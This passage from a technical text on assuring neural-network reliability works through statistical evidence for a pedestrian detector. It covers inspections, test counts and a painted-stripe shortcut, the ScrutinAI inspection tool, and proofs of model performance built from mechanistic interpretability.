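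The engineers could instead run 1,000 test encounters drawn from real operation. The probability of no failures would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, for a network with the shortcut and 0.99 for a network without it. The table compares the results.

| Evidence | Probability of the shortcut | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.0050 |
| Inspection finds nothing | 33% | 0.0033 |
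| Inspection raises an alarm | 75% | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 failure-free encounters from real operation | 0.004% | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 failure-free encounters, all with the shortcut cue present | 50% | 0.0050 |
| The same encounters, and inspection finds nothing | 33% | 0.0033 |

A clean inspection doubles the odds that the network is sound. About 69 failure-free encounters in real operation would do the same, and the delivery vehicle could collect them in seven hours. An inspection replaces more encounters if the shortcut rarely causes a failure. If a network with the shortcut failed only 1 time in 1,000, it would take about 700 failure-free encounters to match the inspection, provided the cue was just as easy to spot.

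The 1,000 encounters look so powerful partly because the example allows only two failure probabilities, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, which are easy to tell apart. A detector that misses 2 obstacles in 10,000 for some other reason would still have an 82% chance of passing, so the 1,000 encounters can't replace the 29,956 that the reliability statement requires.

In the last two rows of the table, everyone in the test recordings crosses at a painted crossing. Only the inspection changes the estimate here, because a clean run is equally likely with or without the shortcut. The run leaves the probability of the shortcut at 50%, and a million more encounters of the same kind would not change that.

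In practice, the assessor will not know whether the recordings share the shortcut. If there is a 10% chance that they do, 1,000 failure-free encounters lower the expected failure probability to about 0.0009. Further testing hardly lowers it, because the remaining doubt is about the recordings. A clean inspection still nearly halves it, to 0.0005.

This calculation depends on knowing the inspector's error rates. Suppose the engineers estimated them by testing her on 20 networks with shortcuts and 20 sound networks, and she detected 12 of the faulty networks and objected to 4 of the sound ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 36% to 81% for her detection rate and 6% to 44% for her false alarm rate. At the favourable ends of both intervals (81% and 6%), the expected failure probability after a clean inspection is 0.0017. At the unfavourable ends (36% and 44%), it is 0.0053, which is higher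 than before the inspection because she would object to sound networks more often than to faulty ones.

Adding inspectors helps only if they don't all miss the same shortcuts. If five inspectors with the original error rates independently find nothing, the probability of a shortcut falls to 3%. But suppose a fifth of shortcuts leave no recognizable trace in the maps, so the inspectors respond to those networks as they would to sound ones. Five clean reports then lower the probability only to 17%, and a hundred inspectors could not lower it much further.

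### From a suspicion to a count

Engineers get more from an inspection if they treat its result as a suspicion and then test it.

Suppose the saliency maps for the delivery vehicle's detector highlight painted stripes. The engineers take 2,000 recorded encounters in which the detector found every pedestrian, and they edit the stripes out of the images. The detector now misses 180 of the pedestrians. Clumsy editing could also confuse the detector, so they go back to the original images and edit an equally large patch of plain road instead. The detector then misses only 4. Most of the 180 misses are therefore due to removing the stripes.

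This measures the effect in edited images. To measure it on the road, the engineers stage crossings at places without stripes. If the detector misses 9% of people there too, and 1% of encounters in service happen at such places, the shortcut causes 9 misses in 10,000 encounters, which is nine times the limit.

After retraining the network, the engineers repeat the staged crossings with new scenes. If they allot half of the overall limit on misses to crossings without stripes, the detector may miss at most 0.5% of people there. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 598 staged encounters without a miss. A random sample would need almost 60,000 encounters to include that many at crossings without stripes. The engineers can avoid collecting such a large sample because the inspection gave them a reason to test these crossings separately. They still have to test the detector in all the other conditions.

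The finding then goes into the assurance case as an objection to the claim that the test data match the delivery routes. To answer the objection, the entry should include the number of misses before and after retraining and the estimated share of encounters without stripes. If that share later rises from 1% to 3%, an assessor can see that these crossings alone might cause 1.5 misses in 10,000 encounters, and that the claim no longer holds.

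### ScrutinAI

*ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) documents part of this process for a pedestrian detector. The paper describes an interactive tool of the same name from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The tool displays a network's outputs alongside a table describing each scene and pedestrian, with entries such as the angle of the sun, the person's age and the number of visible pixels. An analyst looks through the data, forms a hypothesis, selects the relevant cases with a text query, and reports the findings to the developers. The tool leaves out the network's inner workings so that analysts can focus on what the images show.

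The case study examined an intermediate version of a detector trained on synthetic street scenes. The analysts found 40 pedestrians in the most safety-critical category whom the detector had missed even though no object blocked the view of them. They suspected that position mattered, and a plot showed that 36 of the 40 were at the edges of the images. Most of those at the edges were cut off by the frame and barely visible.

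More worryingly, a plot of position against visible pixels revealed that the detector had also missed some large pedestrians, including one standing in the middle of an image, although it found people sitting in or hiding behind a tree. The analysts reported this weakness and also noted that the most critical category included people who were almost invisible. According to Haedecke and colleagues, both findings led to improvements in the next release.

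This is good evidence that inspection can find faults that an overall score hides. The paper reports 40 misses but not the number of pedestrians in the category, so the miss rate is unknown. The detector may have been worse at the edges, or most pedestrians in the category may have been there. The paper also does not report how much the next release improved.

If the developers excluded almost invisible pedestrians from the evaluation, up to 36 of the 40 misses could disappear without any change to the detector. Excluding them may be justified if an earlier image or another camera showed them clearly. But a person at the edge of the image, close to the car, may be about to step in front of it. Engineers should therefore decide on the exclusions before they see the results, and apply them to detected pedestrians as well as missed ones. Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road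 traffic* gives examples of limits that a safety argument could state: heights from 50 to 250 centimetres, distances from 3 to 50 metres, and less than half of the person hidden.

Related projects measure performance in more detail. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* maps how well a network marks pedestrians at each position in a scene. The network did better on closer pedestrians, as expected, but the map was not symmetric, so something other than distance also mattered. That asymmetry would be a good starting point for a targeted test. Haedecke, Mock and Akila (2023) give a longer account of ScrutinAI, with two case studies on pedestrian detection. *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance* (Görge, Haedecke and Mock, 2023) applies the tool to medicine and examines how differences between experts' labels affect a network's measured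 performance.

### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. If it succeeds, the result can be the basis of a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 very small transformers. They trained each one, from a different random starting point, to read a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of sequences.

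Gross and colleagues examined the weights of one network and found that it uses a simple method. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies the number it attends to. Measurements on all 151 networks supported this explanation.

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof relies on how the network combines its inputs. It requires checking only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network is right when each of the other numbers appears on its own, it is also right when they appear together. Proofs can be shorter still if they use the explanation itself, for example that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. These proofs have to assume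 the worst possible effect for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Each proof gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every sequence is equally likely. This limit is certain, whereas a limit from a sample holds only with some level of confidence. But the shorter proofs give loose limits. A proven accuracy of at least 95.31% allows a failure rate of up to 4.69%, about 59 times the true average. Testing 63 random sequences without finding an error would support the same limit with 95% confidence.

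The main difficulty is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a network's weight matrices separately, each approximation was close. But they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst way, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They expect this to be a problem in other networks too, because there may be no short explanation for why the errors cancel out.

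A proof can help to judge an explanation even if the limit it establishes is loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations from any source, because more faithful explanations lead to tighter limits and shorter proofs. Saliency maps have no comparable score. The field still needs such scores, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question how much confidence to place in an explanation when several fit the same behaviour.

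Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand for one task, and researchers have since tried to automate this work. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the original with a single list of features. The proof has to allow for the error that arises when features affect one another. In a small language model that writes stories, this error is still too large for the method to give a useful limit for the whole network, although it does give useful limits within single layers of one type.

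Others use verifiers to check whether an explanation matches the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) studies circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly account for its behaviour. Researchers usually find a circuit by removing components for as long as the remaining ones give nearly the same scores as the full network on sample images. Hadad and colleagues checked whether the scores also stayed close for every small change to those images. They did in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the data set, and the lowest figure was for aircraft taxiing. So an explanation can fit every image an engineer inspects and fail on images that look the same.

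Their own method removes a component only if a verifier proves that the scores stay close. It succeeded in every case with circuits only slightly larger, but took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second. The proof also shows only that the circuit closely matches the network, and both could be wrong about the image. For language models, researchers use simpler networks as readable stand-ins for the original. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) certifies how closely these stand-ins match the original, but so far only one layer at a time.

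Gross and colleagues suggested avoiding the compounding errors by estimating what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) do this for simple networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They start from a known distribution of inputs and approximate the distribution of activations layer by layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's average output can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

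The method is especially good at estimating rare events. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. An event that rare would almost certainly not have occurred in 5,695 samples. The method comes close to calculating a failure rate from a network's weights, but the networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a simple formula. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks, and inputs known only from examples, as open problems. The delivery vehicle's detector is a trained network, and its engineers know its inputs only from recordings.
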